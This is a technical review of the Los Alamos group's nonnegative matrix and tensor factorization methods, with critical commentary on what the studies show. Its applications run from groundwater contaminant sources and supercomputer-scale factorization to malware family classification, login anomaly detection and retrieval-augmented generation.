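The Green's function replaces the free signals in H. In ordinary NMF, every entry of both factors is unknown, so nine wells, four sources and 80 measurement dates give 36 + 320 = 356 unknowns. Here there are only 15: a strength and two coordinates for each source, plus u, D₁ and D₂, which all sources share. The same source can also produce a differently shaped pulse at each well, which ordinary NMF does not allow. The group called the method hybrid NMF (HNMF), although it keeps little of NMF beyond the sum of nonnegative contributions and is fitted by standard nonlinear least squares.

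To choose the number of sources, HNMF repeats the fit from up to 10,000 random starting guesses and clusters the estimated positions and strengths. It rejects any number of sources for which the average silhouette width is 0.7 or less. From the rest, it picks the number with the best Akaike information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. This relies less on the researcher's judgment than the 2013 method did, though the researcher still has to choose the silhouette threshold.

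In one test with a single source, assuming two or three sources made the fit worse. HNMF calculates the error from the cluster averages, and an average of solutions that disagree usually fits badly. An individual solution with extra sources can still fit as well as a one-source solution, because the extra sources can have zero strength.

Stanev and colleagues tested the method on seven synthetic data sets. The simulated wells provided four measurements a year for 20 years, starting 10 years after the releases, with a little random noise. HNMF found the correct number of sources every time. Four of the data sets had instantaneous releases at single points:

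| Sources | Wells | Estimated flow speed (true value 0.05 km/year) | Largest error in a source coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0501 | 2 m |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0522 | 1 m |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0513 | 56 m |
| 4 | 9 | 0.0502 | 3 m |

The last row ignores two reversed signs in the published coordinates, which are probably misprints. The paper puts the coordinate errors at about 2%, but the 56 meters in the third row are an error of 7%.

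The other three data sets each had two sources and four wells, plus a complication. In one, the contaminant came from square areas instead of points, so G had to be integrated over each square. In another, the sources leaked continuously, so G had to be integrated over time. In the third, the aquifer had a boundary that the contaminant could not cross, which can be modeled by adding a mirror image of each source on the other side. The largest error in a source's strength was 10%, for one of the square sources.

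These are strong results for so few wells, but Stanev and colleagues generated the data with the same formulas they then fitted to it. They also supplied the release time and the direction of flow, and assumed that the water moved at the same velocity everywhere. The tests therefore show only that the records contain enough information to locate the sources when the model is right. The team left real data for later work, so the tests don't show how the method performs in a real aquifer, where the flow bends around rocks and changes with the seasons.

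### Mixtures that add up to one

Much less physics is needed if each well provides measurements of several chemicals. In a 2017 study of contaminated groundwater, Vesselinov, Alexandrov and their colleague O'Malley treated the water in each well as a mixture of a few types of water, each with its own chemical composition. The rows of the table are wells and the columns are chemicals, so H contains the compositions and W contains the share of each type in each well. The shares in each well cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

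In a made-up example, three wells contain two chemicals in concentrations of (6, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 5). The water in them could be a mixture of two sources with compositions (8, 2) and (0, 6), in shares of 75% and 25%, 50% and 50%, and 25% and 75%. In ordinary NMF, doubling the first composition to (16, 4) and halving its shares would not change the fit. The mixing constraint rules this out, because the shares in each well would no longer add up to 100%. The constraint therefore fixes the scale of the source concentrations, which matters for cleanup.

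The solution is still not unique, because the compositions (10, 1) and (0, 6) fit the three wells equally well, with shares of 60% and 40% in the first well. On a graph, the wells lie on a straight line between the two sources, and the data do not determine how far beyond the outermost wells the sources are.

Vesselinov, Mudunuru and colleagues (2018) report in *Unsupervised Machine Learning Based on Non-Negative Tensor Factorization for Analyzing Reactive-Mixing* that the group's contaminant studies with NMFk covered both simulated data and field observations. With simulated data, researchers can compare the estimated compositions with the true ones. At a real site the true compositions are unknown, so hydrologists have to judge whether the result agrees with the site's history and geology. Agreement makes the result plausible, but it is weaker evidence than recovering a known source because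 an expert might find more than one answer plausible.

### From wells and chemicals to tensors

Environmental agencies usually sample the same wells repeatedly, which adds a third index, the date. Suppose they measure 10 chemicals in 20 wells on 40 dates. To use NMF, one must flatten the data into a matrix, for instance with one row for each well and one column for each of the 400 combinations of date and chemical. Each pattern NMF finds then consists of 400 separate numbers. Shuffling the columns would not change the result, because the algorithm does not use the fact that certain columns refer to the same chemical or the same date. It may therefore return a source whose chemical composition changes arbitrarily from one date to the next. If a source has a fixed composition and a single time course, 10 + 40 = 50 numbers describe it, and these are much easier to estimate from noisy data.

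In a 2018 contaminant study, Vesselinov, Alexandrov and O'Malley kept the three indices and used a Tucker decomposition with no negative entries. The columns of the three factor matrices are well patterns, time courses and chemical compositions, respectively. Each entry of the core gives how strongly one well pattern, one time course and one composition occur together. The numbers of well patterns, time courses and compositions can differ. For example, two spills of different chemicals on the same day might follow the same time course, so the core would need a size of 2 along the chemical dimension but only 1 along time. The CP format would need two terms, each with its own copy of the time course.

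This flexibility also means that a Tucker decomposition lacks the uniqueness the CP form often has. One can multiply a factor matrix by an invertible matrix and the core by its inverse without changing the fit. Nonnegativity rules out some of these alternatives, as it does in NMF, but not necessarily all of them. Researchers who keep the third index therefore still need to check whether repeated runs agree.

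The group's program for this is NTFk, in which T stands for tensor. The user has to choose a number of features for each of the core's three dimensions, rather than a single number. If each number can range from 1 to 5, there are 125 combinations. According to SmartTensors' documentation for *NTFk*, these numbers can be estimated jointly or independently. To estimate one of them, the program applies the NMFk procedure of repeated runs and clustering to the columns of the matching factor matrix.

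### Separating the stages of a reaction

Vesselinov and colleagues used NTFk on more than 2,000 computer simulations of a chemical reaction. Chemical A starts in the left half of a square and chemical B in the right half. They react instantly to form C wherever they meet. A pattern of vortices sets how fast the chemicals spread in each direction. Each simulation covers 1,000 moments on a grid of 81 by 81 points, or about 6.6 million numbers. The researchers factored the combined concentration of A and C and the combined concentration of B and C, which both obey simpler equations than the concentration of C does. They then calculated the concentration of C from the results.

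The cores had sizes of 2 to 4 for time, 2 to 14 for x and 3 to 15 for y. The largest core and its factor matrices would hold about 7,200 numbers, roughly a thousandth of the original data. The spatial dimensions need more features because the format builds every map from products of a function of x and a function of y, and a vortex takes several such products to represent.

The researchers clustered only the time features. They usually found three, which they attributed to three kinds of mixing:

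- Mixing along the vortices (longitudinal dispersion) produces a sharp rise in C at the start, which soon fades.
- Mixing across the vortices (transverse dispersion) comes later and is slower.
- Molecular diffusion takes over at the end. Its curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the square root of time, as one would expect for diffusion.

When the researchers strongly distorted the vortices, the first feature faded more slowly and a fourth feature appeared. They attributed the fourth to effects at the edges of the square.

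The data came from a simulation, so the true concentration of C was known everywhere, and the factorization reproduced it well. But the simulation does not record how much of C each kind of mixing produced. The researchers inferred this from the shapes of the curves and how they changed with the settings, which is closer to how experts judge field data than to a test with known sources. There may not be a correct answer, because the kinds of mixing interact and their effects do not add up. In some cases the peak concentration of a single feature exceeded 0.5, the highest value in the input data, which is impossible if nonnegative features add up exactly to the data. Vesselinov and colleagues attributed this to estimation error and suggested adding a constraint that limits concentrations to 0.5.

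They also extended the time features past time 1, where the data ended, and compared these predictions with longer simulations. For weakly distorted vortices the predictions were good, although in one example the error grew from 1.59 at time 1 to 2.66 at time 1.2. For strongly distorted vortices the predicted average concentration was too high, because the simulated curve leveled off and the extended one did not. This test had a known answer, but it mainly measured how well a smooth curve can be extended, so features with the wrong physical labels could have done just as well.

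### Phase separation in block copolymers

The group also applied nonnegative tensor factorization to materials. A block copolymer is a long molecule made of different types of sections, called blocks. Different types of blocks often repel each other and separate as the material cools. But because the blocks are joined, they can only form small regions, not two layers like oil and water.

*Nonnegative Canonical Tensor Decomposition with Linear Constraints* (2019) analyzes a simulated copolymer. The data give the density of A blocks at each point of a 64-by-64 lattice at 11 temperatures, or 45,056 numbers in all. An earlier study had estimated that the data require two features for temperature and three for each spatial direction. A Tucker decomposition with these numbers of features has 424 entries, including 18 in its core.

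The factorization is still hard to interpret, because any temperature feature can combine with any of the nine pairs of spatial features. The 2019 paper therefore then factored the core itself into a CP form with four terms. Each term has one temperature curve, one profile in x and one profile in y, so it can be examined as a separate part of the material's behavior. The four temperature curves are all combinations of the same two features. A direct CP decomposition with four terms would have treated the curves as unrelated and needed 556 numbers, compared with 438 for the two-step version.

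The densities contain no measurement error because the data are simulated. However, nobody built two temperature features into the simulation the way Stanev and colleagues built in two or three contaminant sources, so there is no known correct number of features to compare with. The two features may represent the mixed and separated states. Polymer theory predicts the temperature at which the blocks separate, so a feature that appeared at that temperature would be good evidence of this.

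## 2018 to 2023: Factorization on supercomputers and quantum annealers

The Los Alamos methods factor the same data many times, which is quick for a few wells but slow for the output of a large simulation. In *Distributed Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Determination of the Number of Latent Features*, Chennupati, Vangara and colleagues (2020) call for more than 30 runs for each candidate number of features, so trying every number from 2 to 10 takes at least 270 factorizations. Each factorization also takes longer on a larger table. When factoring a table X with n rows and m columns into r features, every iteration computes two products, XHᵀ and WᵀX, which take nmr multiplications each.

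The team's largest test table had 16,777,216 rows and 8,192 columns, or about one terabyte of data. If each of the 270 runs took 100 iterations, they would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, which would take more than seven weeks on a processor core that performs 10 billion per second. The table is about eight times as large as the memory of one computer in Grizzly, the Los Alamos cluster that the team used. Between 2020 and 2022, the team published several programs that divide this work among many processors.

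### Splitting the table among processors

Most NMF algorithms perform the same matrix multiplications and differ mainly in how they use the results, according to *MPI-FAUN* (2016), which describes an earlier parallel framework. These multiplications often take up most of the running time and are easy to divide among processors.

The simplest way is to cut the table into strips of rows. Each processor holds one strip of X, the matching rows of W and a full copy of H. One iteration of Lee and Seung's multiplicative update then has four steps:

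1. Each processor computes HHᵀ and the product of its own strip with Hᵀ. This is all it needs to update its rows of W.
2. It uses the new rows to compute its contribution to WᵀW, which has r × r entries, and to WᵀX, which has r × m entries.
3. The processors add up their contributions, and each receives the totals. Programmers call this operation an all-reduce.
4. Each processor updates its copy of H.

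Suppose that one processor holds samples 1 and 2 of the small fluorescence table, and another holds sample 3. The rows of W are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The first processor's contribution to WᵀX has the rows (20, 13, 12) and (16, 14, 15), and the second's has the rows (36, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Their sum has the rows (56, 22, 12) and (16, 14, 15), which is what one processor would get from the whole table. Each processor sends only the six numbers in its contribution and four more for WᵀW, however many samples it holds.

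The processors can divide the other parts of NMFk similarly. To create the slightly different versions of the data, each processor multiplies its own entries by random numbers close to 1, without communicating with the others. The clustering relies on cosine similarity, which is based on sums over the entries of two patterns, so each processor can calculate part of each sum.

Communication limits the speedup from adding processors. Doubling their number halves the rows each one holds, and therefore the time it spends on multiplications. But WᵀX still has r × m entries, and every processor needs all of them. Beyond some point, the processors spend more time exchanging totals than calculating.

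Chennupati and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the table into a grid of blocks, a layout they took from an existing open-source library. With 900 processors in a 30-by-30 grid, a table with 54,000 rows and columns becomes 900 blocks of 1,800 by 1,800. Each contribution to WᵀX then has 1,800 columns instead of 54,000, although updating W now requires communication too. For a table of fixed size with 50 features, increasing the number of cores from 144 to 900 cut the time for ten runs from 632 to 169 seconds. They describe the scaling as almost linear, but the program ran only 3.7 times as fast on 6.25 times as many cores.

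Graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices much faster than CPUs, so communication becomes the bottleneck sooner. Boureima, Bhattarai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Out-of-Memory NMF on CPU/GPU Architectures*, factored a 32-gigabyte table on computers with four GPUs each. With 8 features, the time fell in proportion to the number of computers up to eight. With 16 features, this held only up to four computers, and with more than 16 it did not hold at all. In one case, the all-reduce took up more than 80% of the update that needs it when two computers were used, and more than 98% with the largest number tested.

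Chennupati and colleagues also tested the parallel program's accuracy on 100 small synthetic tables with 2 to 25 features. The recovered features had an average correlation of 0.995 with the true ones. They then tried the program on Swimmer, a standard set of 256 simple images of a torso with its limbs in different positions. It found 16 features, which correspond to the positions of the limbs.

### Tables larger than a GPU's memory

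A GPU has its own memory, which is usually much smaller than the computer's main memory. On Kodiak, another Los Alamos cluster, each GPU has 16 gigabytes. Boureima and colleagues estimate that NMFk needs about four times as much memory as the table alone, because it also holds a randomly altered copy of the table, the product WH for checking the error, and the factors with their intermediate results.

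WH is the easiest of these to avoid storing. The program can compute a few rows of WH at a time, add the squared differences between them and the same rows of X to a running total, and discard the rows. This matters most for sparse tables, in which nearly all entries are zero. A table with a million rows and a million columns, of which one entry in a thousand is nonzero, takes about 12 gigabytes if the computer stores just the nonzero entries and their positions. WH generally has no zeros, so storing it would take 4 terabytes.

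If the table itself does not fit on the GPU, the program keeps it in main memory and sends it over in blocks of rows. For each block, the GPU updates the matching rows of W and uses them to compute the block's contribution to WᵀW and WᵀX. It adds these to running totals and returns the new rows of W. After the last block, the program uses the totals to update H. This is the same calculation as with strips on separate processors, except that one GPU works through its blocks in turn. The program sends each block to the GPU once per iteration, instead of twice as in another layout that Boureima and colleagues considered.

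Copying takes time, so the GPU receives the next blocks while it is still working on the current one. Keeping more blocks on the GPU uses more memory. In the tests, keeping two or more blocks there at once was always faster than keeping one, but keeping 16 was never the fastest.

These tests used an 8-gigabyte table split into 32 blocks. When it processed one block at a time, the program needed about 0.27 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with an estimated 24 gigabytes for an ordinary implementation. The GPUs had 40 gigabytes each, so they could have held everything at once.

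The GPU program was also 32 to 76 times as fast as the group's earlier program on an equal number of ordinary 18-core processors. Part of this gain came from a better communication library. With more than two units, communication alone was about 80 to 100 times as fast.

### Tensor trains and networks of relations

The group also used its parallel NMF to decompose tensors. TT-SVD, the standard algorithm for building a tensor train, usually produces cores with negative entries. *Distributed Non-Negative Tensor Train Decomposition* (Bhattarai, Vangara and colleagues, 2020) keeps that algorithm's sequence of splits but does each split with NMF, using the singular value decomposition only to choose the rank. Between splits, the program uses a shared file system to rearrange the data, which are spread over many processors. On a synthetic 500-gigabyte tensor with four indices, built from a train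 with ranks 20, 30 and 40, the method reduced storage by a factor of about 164,000 with a relative error of 0.0003%. Real data were much harder to compress. For photographs of 38 faces in different lighting, a nonnegative train with an error of 4% took up nearly as much space as the original. At the highest compression, a factor of about 25,500, the train contained 192 numbers and had an error of 55%. When the team added noise to the photographs, the nonnegative train restored them slightly better than an ordinary one.

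RESCAL is a factorization for relations between members of the same group, such as exports, tourism and treaties between countries. If X(i, j, t) is the strength of relation t from country i to country j, RESCAL approximates it as

X(i, j, t) ≈ the sum over all p and q of A(i, p) R(p, q, t) A(j, q)

A(i, p) is the degree to which country i belongs to community p, and R(p, q, t) is the strength of relation t from community p to community q. The same A appears on both sides, so a country has the same memberships as an exporter and as an importer, while R can differ between the two directions. *Distributed non-negative RESCAL with Automatic Model Selection for Exascale Data* (Bhattarai, Kharat and colleagues, 2022) combined this model with the group's usual clustering of repeated runs. The method found four communities in data on 56 relations between 14 countries. One consisted of China, Cuba,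 Poland and the Soviet Union, and another of the United States and the United Kingdom. Egypt, India and Israel each belonged to two communities. The paper calls four the correct number, but the true number for real countries is unknown, so the only evidence for four is that the communities are plausible.

### The largest runs

All the data in the following table are synthetic. A dash means that the authors state no total running time in the text.

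| Program | Data | Machine | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnMFk (2020) | 1 TB matrix | Grizzly, 4,096 cores | Found the correct 7 features | Almost 14 hours |
| pyDNMFk-GPU (2022) | 1.1 TB matrix | Kodiak | Found the correct 8 features | About 1 hour |
| pyDNMF-GPU (2022) | 340 TB matrix | Summit, about 25,000 GPUs | Measured scaling | – |
| pyDNMF-GPU (2022) | 11 EB sparse matrix, density 10⁻⁶ | Summit, about 25,000 GPUs | Measured scaling | – |
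| Distributed tensor train (2020) | 500 GB tensor | Grizzly | Compressed the data | – |
| pyDRESCALk (2022) | 11.5 TB tensor | Grizzly, 4,096 cores | Found the correct 10 communities | About 3 hours |
| pyDRESCALk (2022) | 9.5 EB sparse tensor, density 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ | Grizzly, 23,000 cores | Timed 100 iterations | – |

An exabyte (EB) is a million terabytes, so the two exabyte figures stand out. The sparse matrix on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 2.89 × 10¹² rows and about a million columns. It would take up 11 exabytes if the computer stored every zero. But only one entry in a million was nonzero, and the compressed matrix took about 34 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the dense one. (The factors are still large, because they are not sparse. With eight features, W alone would take about 92 terabytes.)

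The GPUs in this run had 394 terabytes of combined memory. Boureima and colleagues kept both the data and the factors there and computed only the intermediate products in pieces. The run therefore did not stream blocks from main memory, a method they tested on the 8-gigabyte table. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Not too big* (2023) announced a world record for factorizing huge data sets and described how the algorithm cycles data in and out of memory, but did not mention that the data were synthetic or had stayed on the GPUs.

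The run was still a serious test of the software. For the sparse matrix, the time stayed nearly constant as the data and the number of GPUs grew together. For the dense matrix, the update that needs communication took about ten times as long as the other update and scaled poorly.

The run on the sparse matrix did not test how well the program finds hidden features. With a million columns and a density of one in a million, the matrix had an average of about one nonzero entry per row. A row with a single entry gives no information about which columns belong together, so there would have been little to find. The largest matrix for which Boureima and colleagues report the number of features was the 1.1-terabyte one. In the RESCAL paper, Bhattarai and colleagues claim to have identified the communities in the 9.5-exabyte tensor, but they report only timings for it. Communication took more than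 90% of the time, so making the tensor sparser hardly made the program faster.

### Factorization on a quantum annealer

The group also tried quantum annealers, such as those made by D-Wave. A quantum annealer searches for the combination of zeros and ones that minimizes a formula whose terms contain either one variable or the product of two. To use such a machine, O'Malley, Vesselinov and colleagues (2017), in *Nonnegative/binary matrix factorization with a D-Wave quantum annealer*, required every entry of H to be 0 or 1, so that each feature is either present or absent. An ordinary computer calculated W, whose entries could be any nonnegative numbers.

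For a fixed W, each column of H is a separate problem. If v is the matching column of the data, the task is to choose zeros and ones q₁, q₂, … that minimize ‖v − Wq‖². The square of 0 or 1 is the same number, so expanding the expression leaves only a constant, single variables and products of pairs:

f(q) = the sum over j of aⱼqⱼ + the sum over all pairs j < l of bⱼₗqⱼqₗ

Here aⱼ is the squared length of feature j minus twice its dot product with v, and bⱼₗ is twice the dot product of features j and l. For example, with the features (4, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 3) and the data (4, 3, 3), the formula is −21q₁ − 17q₂ + 4q₁q₂. Its value is 0 with neither feature, −21 with only the first, −17 with only the second and −34 with both. The minimum correctly selects both features, which add up to exactly (4, 3, 3).

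The number of variables equals the number of features, regardless of the size of the data. O'Malley and colleagues used 35 features for 2,429 images of faces. The wiring of the D-Wave 2X limited the number of features. Every pair of variables interacts in this problem, but each quantum bit (qubit) on the chip connects to only a few others, so the researchers linked as many as 19 qubits to represent one variable. A chip with no defects could have handled at most 49 variables.

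The researchers compared the annealer with two conventional programs, Gurobi and qbsolv. They gave the annealer a fixed number of attempts at each problem, then measured how long each program took to find a solution at least as good. In total, qbsolv took 20 to 50 times as long as the annealer, mainly because it was extremely slow on a few problems. Gurobi took 61 times as long when the annealer had 10 attempts, 7 times as long when it had 100 and 1.2 times as long when it had 1,000. When the annealer had 10,000 attempts, Gurobi was 6.4 times as fast.

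These times include only the annealing. Ten attempts took 0.2 milliseconds, but programming the chip took about 15 milliseconds per problem. With programming time included, Gurobi would be faster in all four tests, even without counting the time to send the problem over the internet. The researchers did not claim a quantum advantage. They noted that letting the annealer set the target might favor it, and that running qbsolv briefly and then switching to Gurobi would probably beat the annealer. Ordinary NMF reproduced the images with about half the error, although its H had far fewer zeros.

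*Reverse Annealing for Nonnegative/Binary Matrix Factorization* (2020) used the laboratory's newer D-Wave 2000Q. It again treated the columns separately and linked several qubits to represent each variable.

### SmartTensors

The group gathered these programs in its SmartTensors suite, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) presented in March 2021 and which later won an R&D 100 award. It is a collection of separate packages. Those that Los Alamos National Laboratory lists include:

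- pyDNMFk, for distributed NMF with a choice of the number of features. The 2020 version by Chennupati and colleagues was in C++, and this one is in Python.
- cuda-pyDNMFk, for data too large for memory, the problem that Boureima and colleagues addressed. CUDA is the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs.
- pyDNTNK, for nonnegative tensor trains and a related format, hierarchical Tucker.
- pyDRESCALk, for RESCAL.
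- pyHNMFk, for locating the sources of spreading contaminants, as in the group's work from 2016.
- pyQBTNs, for factoring matrices and tensors of zeros and ones on D-Wave annealers.

The suite also has packages that extract features from text and other data, detect anomalies and protect AI models against manipulated inputs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *SmartTensors AI Software for Big Data Analysis* offers most of the packages for download. According to the laboratory, they run on anything from laptops to supercomputers.

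The laboratory funded this work from its own research budget, through a project called Tensor Networks: Robust Unsupervised Machine Learning for Big-Data Analytics. The papers on distributed NMF, tensor trains and RESCAL all acknowledge internal grant 20190020DR, which is probably this project, and the grant number suggests that it began in 2019. The two 2022 papers also acknowledge the National Nuclear Security Administration's office for nonproliferation research.

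## 2020 to 2026: Sorting documents and detecting malicious software

From 2020 on, part of the Los Alamos group applied NMFk to scientific papers, malicious software and computer logs, while other members began to use tensors to solve equations. The group collected many of its text and security methods in a library called Tensor Extraction of Latent Features (T-ELF), which it released in 2023. In text, the latent features are topics, which the group has more recently used to help language models find documents.

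### Topics from two tables

To factor a collection of documents, the group builds a table X with a row for each word and a column for each document. Under the weighting used, called TF-IDF, an entry is larger if the word occurs often in the document and smaller if it occurs in many other documents, so common words do not dominate. Each column of W is then a topic, represented as a list of weighted words, and each column of H gives the strength of every topic in one document.

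X does not record which words occur near each other. The group's semantic version of the method, SeNMFk, therefore adds a second table M, which has a row for each word and a column for each neighboring word. Eren, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *SeNMFk-SPLIT*, counted a pair of words each time they occurred within 100 words of each other. Some pairs are frequent only because both words are common, so M compares the count with what chance would produce. *Analysis of Legal Documents via Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2021), a study from outside the group, gives the formula, which with Eren and colleagues' settings becomes

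M(i, j) = max(log(c(i, j) T / (c(i) c(j))) − log 4, 0)

Here c(i, j) is the count for the pair, c(i) and c(j) are the totals for the two words, and T is the total for all pairs. If T is 10,000 and the two words have totals of 100 and 50, the pair would occur 0.5 times by chance. If it actually occurs 10 times, it scores log 5, or about 1.6. A pair scores zero if it occurs less than four times as often as chance predicts.

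SeNMFk then looks for nonnegative W, H and G that minimize

½‖X − WH‖² + α‖M − WG‖²

Both terms contain the same W, so the topics have to fit both tables. α sets how much the second table counts. In practice, the program joins the two tables and factors them as one, as *Topic Analysis of Superconductivity Literature by Semantic Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes.

Suppose that three short documents each use only one of the words "malware", "trojan" and "protein". Elsewhere in the collection, "malware" and "trojan" often occur together. With made-up scores, the joined table is:

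| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Near "malware" | Near "trojan" | Near "protein" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malware | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| trojan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| protein | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With two topics and only the three document columns, a topic that gives equal weight to "malware" and "trojan" has a squared error of 4, and so does one that pairs "malware" with "protein". The documents alone therefore give no reason to prefer the sensible pair. With all six columns, the error is still 4 for "malware" and "trojan" but rises to 7 for "malware" and "protein", so documents 1 and 2 are placed in the same topic even though they share no words.

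The joined table is large, so Eren and colleagues factored X and M separately. They put the two sets of topics side by side in a much smaller table, factored it to find the topics the sets had in common, and then recalculated H from X. They found 46 topics in 168,177 abstracts about artificial intelligence. Most are easy to recognize, such as quantum computing and speech recognition. One topic's top words are "gecco", "umda", "lehre", "binval" and "dang". These include the name of a conference and what look like two researchers' surnames, so the topic may reflect just a few papers. Eren and colleagues judged the topics by their most prominent words and by reading a small set of documents. They did not compare the topics with human labels or with the output of another program.

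### Subtopics and the number of topics

A topic such as deep learning is too broad for someone who wants papers on a narrow problem. The group's hierarchical method assigns each document to its strongest topic, then builds a new table from the documents in one topic and factors it. Barron, Eren and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber-Security Knowledge Graph Generation by Hierarchical Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applied this method to 2,178,187 abstracts from arXiv, a public repository of papers. They found 24 topics and split the one on deep learning into 29 subtopics. They then split its security subtopic into three, which together contained 1,276 papers.

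Each document goes into only one branch. A paper about attacks on image recognition might be placed under computer vision at the second level, and a search of the security branch would then miss it.

In the early version of NMFk, researchers used their own judgment to choose the number of features. The later version uses a rule. *Semi-supervised Classification of Malware Families Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Eren, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. Every feature must have a silhouette width above 0.80. Among the feature counts that meet this requirement, the program uses a statistical test to find the point beyond which adding features no longer changes the distribution of errors.

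T-ELF can also shorten the search with a method called Binary Bleed, which looks for the largest number of topics whose silhouette width is above a threshold. If 23 topics pass, for example, it can skip every smaller number and try only larger ones.

These rules make the choice repeatable but not necessarily correct, as the simulations with mutational signatures showed. The number of topics also depends on the procedure. Barron and colleagues divided papers from every field on arXiv into 20 parts, found between 30 and 80 topics in each, and merged them into 24 topics. That was about half as many as Eren and colleagues had found in arXiv papers on artificial intelligence alone.

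### Malware families

Security analysts sort malicious software (malware) into families because a new file from a known family probably behaves like the others. Most families are rare, but many earlier studies tested their programs only on the few very common ones, which makes the task much easier.

Eren, Bhattarai and colleagues, including Boian Alexandrov, used 388,242 malicious Windows files from the public EMBER-2018 data set. The files belong to 2,898 families, most of which have fewer than ten files, while the largest has many thousands. About 74% of the files kept their family labels, and the program had to label the other 99,216. Of these, 363 belonged to 168 families with no labeled files. The family labels came from antivirus software and contain some errors.

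The program, the HNMFk Classifier, describes each file by features such as its size, the frequency of each byte value and the number of functions it imports. It factors the labeled and unlabeled files together and assigns each file to its strongest latent feature. What happens next depends on the labeled files in each cluster:

- If they all belong to one family, the unlabeled files in the cluster receive that label.
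- If they belong to several families, the program factors the cluster again.
- If the cluster has no labeled files, the program abstains, which means that it leaves the files without a label.

Eren, Bhattarai and colleagues compared the program with XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees, and with a neural network. They also tested XGBoost and LightGBM with SelfTrain, which lets a program learn from its own predictions on unlabeled files. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of each family's files that the program finds. Here it is averaged across families, weighted by family size.

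| Method | Reported F1 | F1 on the files that HNMFk labeled | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNMFk Classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 7.9 days |
| XGBoost with SelfTrain | 0.76 | 0.81 | 4.7 hours |
| XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.80 | 2.9 hours |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.79 | 30 minutes |
| LightGBM | 0.65 | 0.74 | 3.0 hours |
| LightGBM with SelfTrain | 0.64 | 0.70 | 9.4 hours |

According to the study's abstract, the HNMFk Classifier outperformed the other programs with an F1 score of 0.80. But this score excludes the files on which it abstained, while the other programs had to label every file. On the files that the HNMFk Classifier did label, XGBoost was just as accurate, and XGBoost with SelfTrain was slightly better. On this evidence, the factorization is not a better classifier, although it does seem to identify which files are difficult.

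Abstaining would be most useful if it helped analysts find new families. The program abstained on 43% of the files from new families and 22% of those from known ones. Files from new families were so rare, however, that they made up only about 155 of the roughly 22,000 abstentions, or less than 1%. An ordinary classifier could also abstain when its confidence is low, but the study did not test this.

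The researchers also tried splitting every cluster in two instead of using NMFk to determine the number of parts. This cut the running time from 7.9 to 2.8 days, while the F1 score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. This version also abstained less often, which may account for part of the drop in the score.

The method looks more useful when labels are scarce. In a smaller test with ten common families, it outperformed XGBoost once 94% of the files had no label. But it factors all the files together, so it is suited to labeling large batches, not to checking a new file as it arrives. *Catch'em all* (2024) describes a version that archives the latent feature of each pure cluster as a signature, so that later files could be compared with it.

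### Improbable logins

The group's pyCP-APR library searches for unusual events in count data. In a computer network, X(i, j, k) might be the number of times user i logged in from source computer j to destination computer k. Nearly all of these counts are zero, because most people never use most of the computers. Squared error suits such data poorly, as it does counts of mutations.

Chi and Kolda introduced an alternative algorithm, CP-APR, in *On Tensors, Sparsity, and Nonnegative Factorizations* (2011). It treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period. Each entry can have a different average λ, but the averages together form a nonnegative CP model, a sum of terms that each multiply one number for the user, one for the source and one for the destination.

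The algorithm chooses factors to minimize the sum of λ − X log λ over all entries, using a generalization of Lee and Seung's multiplicative update. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *pyCP_APR package* documentation, the library then gives each entry a p-value, with low values indicating anomalies. For a single login, the p-value is the probability of at least one login, 1 − exp(−λ).

For example, suppose one term describes office staff who use a payroll server and another describes engineers who use a code server. An office worker has the values 4 and 0.01 in the two terms, and the worker's computer has 0.5 and 0.1. If the payroll server has the values 1 and 0, then λ is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, and a login has a p-value of 0.86. If the code server has the values 0.001 and 1, then λ is 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. The p-value is also about 0.003, so the program would flag a login there even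 if the worker had a valid password.

*Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization* (Eren, Moore and Alexandrov, 2020) tested the approach on login records from the Los Alamos network. The records include a penetration test, in which security staff attack their own network, so the researchers knew which logins to look for. Earlier programs based on NMF had predicted users' actions well, and the tensor model improved detection of the test attacks. *Electrical Grid Anomaly Detection via Tensor Decomposition* (Most, Eren and colleagues, 2023) applied the same library to control data from a power grid.

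An improbable login can be harmless, for example when an employee changes jobs and starts using unfamiliar computers. The usefulness of such a program therefore depends on how many harmless events analysts have to examine for each real attack.

### Topics for language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the question before a language model answers it. This can make answers about specialized documents more reliable. The program usually searches a vector store, which holds a list of numbers (an embedding) for each passage. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The program can also use a knowledge graph, a database of items, such as papers, authors and topics, and the links between them.

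In their 2024 study of arXiv, Barron and colleagues built a knowledge graph from the 1,276 security papers, using topics and keywords from the factorization. They showed that the graph could be queried, for example to find papers that mention a particular data set, but did not measure its accuracy.

Barron, Grantcharov and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Vector Stores, Knowledge Graphs, and Tensor Factorization*, then connected a larger graph to GPT-4. Its 8,790 papers on malware and anomaly detection fell into 25 topics. They asked GPT-4 200 questions with and without the system, which they called SMART-SLIC:

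| Questions | With SMART-SLIC: attempted | Correct, of those attempted | GPT-4 alone: attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one paper | 100% | 97% | 60% | 20% |
| About a topic | 100% | 92% | 36% | 28% |

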